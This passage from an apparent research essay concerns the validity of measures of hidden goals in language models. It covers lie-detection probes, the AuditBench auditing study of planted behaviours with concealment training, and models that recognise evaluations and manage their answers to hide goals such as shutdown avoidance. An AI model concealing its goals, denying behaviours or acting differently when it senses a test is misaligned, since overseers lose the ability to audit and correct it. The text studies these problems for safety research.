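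Self-reports can fail such a calibration badly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked yes/no questions of a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have the goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers. For 11 of the questions they list, the true answer was yes. The trained model said yes to three of them, and the original model, which had no such goal, to four. Cooney and colleagues suggest that Llama may not be able to introspect on its goals, so the wrong answers need not be lies.

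They also tested lie-detecting probes on 13 models they had trained to hide and deny a behaviour. Scores average the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, so .50 is chance. One existing probe fell from .85 on lies requested by a prompt to .52 on the trained lies, and their own new probe fell from .81 to .65. The existing probe still gave a lie a higher reading than an honest answer about 75% of the time. Much of its drop therefore came from a cut-off that no longer suited the new models, which resembles a failure of scalar invariance.

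*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest published experiment of this kind, tests whether an auditor can find a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including deference to users who are wrong. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

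The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write text openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hurt with others. The agent found deference in 17 of 64 runs by conversation and in 41 of 64 when it could consult transcripts from a separate auditing program. Success also varied with the training, from 51.3% for the easiest combination to 22.2% for the hardest, averaged over tools.

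These rates don't show how well a measure of a known goal would work, which is an easier problem. They also count only correct guesses, so they don't show how often the agent would report a goal in a model that has none. False reports do occur. When the researchers pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have.

Researchers can also manipulate a planted goal by changing the model's internal activity. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing certain internal features reduced the expression of three planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert, from 100% to zero. The control prompts had shown no sign of the objectives before the suppression, so they can't reveal whether it affected anything else. In the goal study, reducing activity along the shutdown direction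 should lower the shutdown score without changing the scores for resources and deference.

### Whether planted goals resemble acquired ones

A planted goal comes from short, narrow training, whereas a goal that a model acquired by itself might develop gradually, alongside many other abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this difference may make their models easier to audit, citing *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). A probe that seems to detect a planted goal may have detected only traces of the training.

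The way a goal is planted also affects which tools detect it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 models with harmless planted habits. A tool that translates activations into words recovered the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation .76). Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a trained model still resembles its original, and averaging its weights with the original's if it doesn't.

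This averaging could also produce graded doses of a goal, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of the trained change. Scores on a valid measure should rise with the behaviour. Traces of training would probably grow with the dose too, so the control variants would need the same averaging.

There may also be no goal to detect. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that existing models with planted behaviours hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user in 23% of new situations. It may have learned a set of responses instead of a belief, in which case a probe that finds no belief is correct. Their own models did better, but the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning stated the hidden belief. This favoured the detector that reads the reasoning, which scored .82.

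### When the model manages its answers

The hardest objection is that an AI model may recognise the tests and adjust its responses to protect its goal. Method error would then depend on the goal, because the models with the most reason to hide their goals would distort their scores the most. This would violate the assumption, made by the factor models described earlier, that a construct and the method factors are unrelated.

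Suppose that the questionnaire and the task would each load .6 on shutdown avoidance if models responded naturally. Suppose also that the models recognise the tests and lower both scores by 1.2 for every standard deviation of the goal, which turns each loading into −.6. The two methods then correlate at −.6 × −.6 = .36, the same as with natural responses, even though models with a stronger goal now tend to score lower on both measures and so look safer.

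Models can notice flaws in tests. Apollo Research found that most leading models checked the size of files that supposedly contained a successor's weights, and that models sometimes concluded from an implausibly small file that the scenario wasn't real. Fewer than 1% of runs contained reasoning in which a model recognised a test and acted on that recognition, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

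Four parts of the design could expose managed answers:

- **Planted goals with concealment training.** The researcher knows which models have the goal. If planting it lowers a score, the measure runs backwards.
- **Probes.** If models manage their words and actions but not their activations, the probe keeps its loading of .6 and correlates at −.36 with both other methods.
- **Paired contexts.** The same task appears with and without signs of a test. If models are hiding the goal, their scores should rise when the signs disappear, and rise most in models with high probe scores.
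- **An outside criterion.** Behaviour in ordinary use should contradict the managed scores.

Each of these methods can fail. Models that researchers taught to conceal their goals may do so differently from models that learned to on their own. A probe that measures the role a model is playing will track the answers the model shaped to make an impression. If a model recognizes both versions of a task as tests, or suspects a test everywhere, its scores won't change between contexts.

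### Reading the results

The table assumes that the researcher has repeated every measurement and has calibrated all three methods.

| Pattern of results | Explanation it favours | Rival it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Methods disagree about a goal, and repeats of one method disagree as much | Random error | The goal itself changes from run to run |
| Different goals correlate more within a method than the same goal does across methods | Method variance | The goals are related, and each method captures its own version of them |
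| Self-reports and tasks are reliable but disagree; documents move only self-reports and demonstrations move only task scores | Separate stated and enacted goals | Each kind of training taught a habit specific to one format |
| All three methods agree on each goal and distinguish it from the others | One construct per goal | Models manage their answers, and the probe follows the role they play |
| Self-reports and tasks agree, but probe scores run in the opposite direction | Managed answers | The probe measures something else, such as attention to the topic |
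| A planted goal moves only the probe score | Concealment, or a lack of introspection | The probe detects traces of the training |
| Planted goals move all three scores, but the methods don't correlate across released models | Sound measures of a goal on which released models hardly differ | Acquired goals differ from planted ones |
| Scores rise when signs of a test disappear, most of all in models with high probe scores | Managed answers | The goal is conditional and is active only in realistic situations |
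| Every score is reliable, but scores for the same goal don't correlate across settings or methods | No settled goal | Several narrow goals, each with its own trigger |
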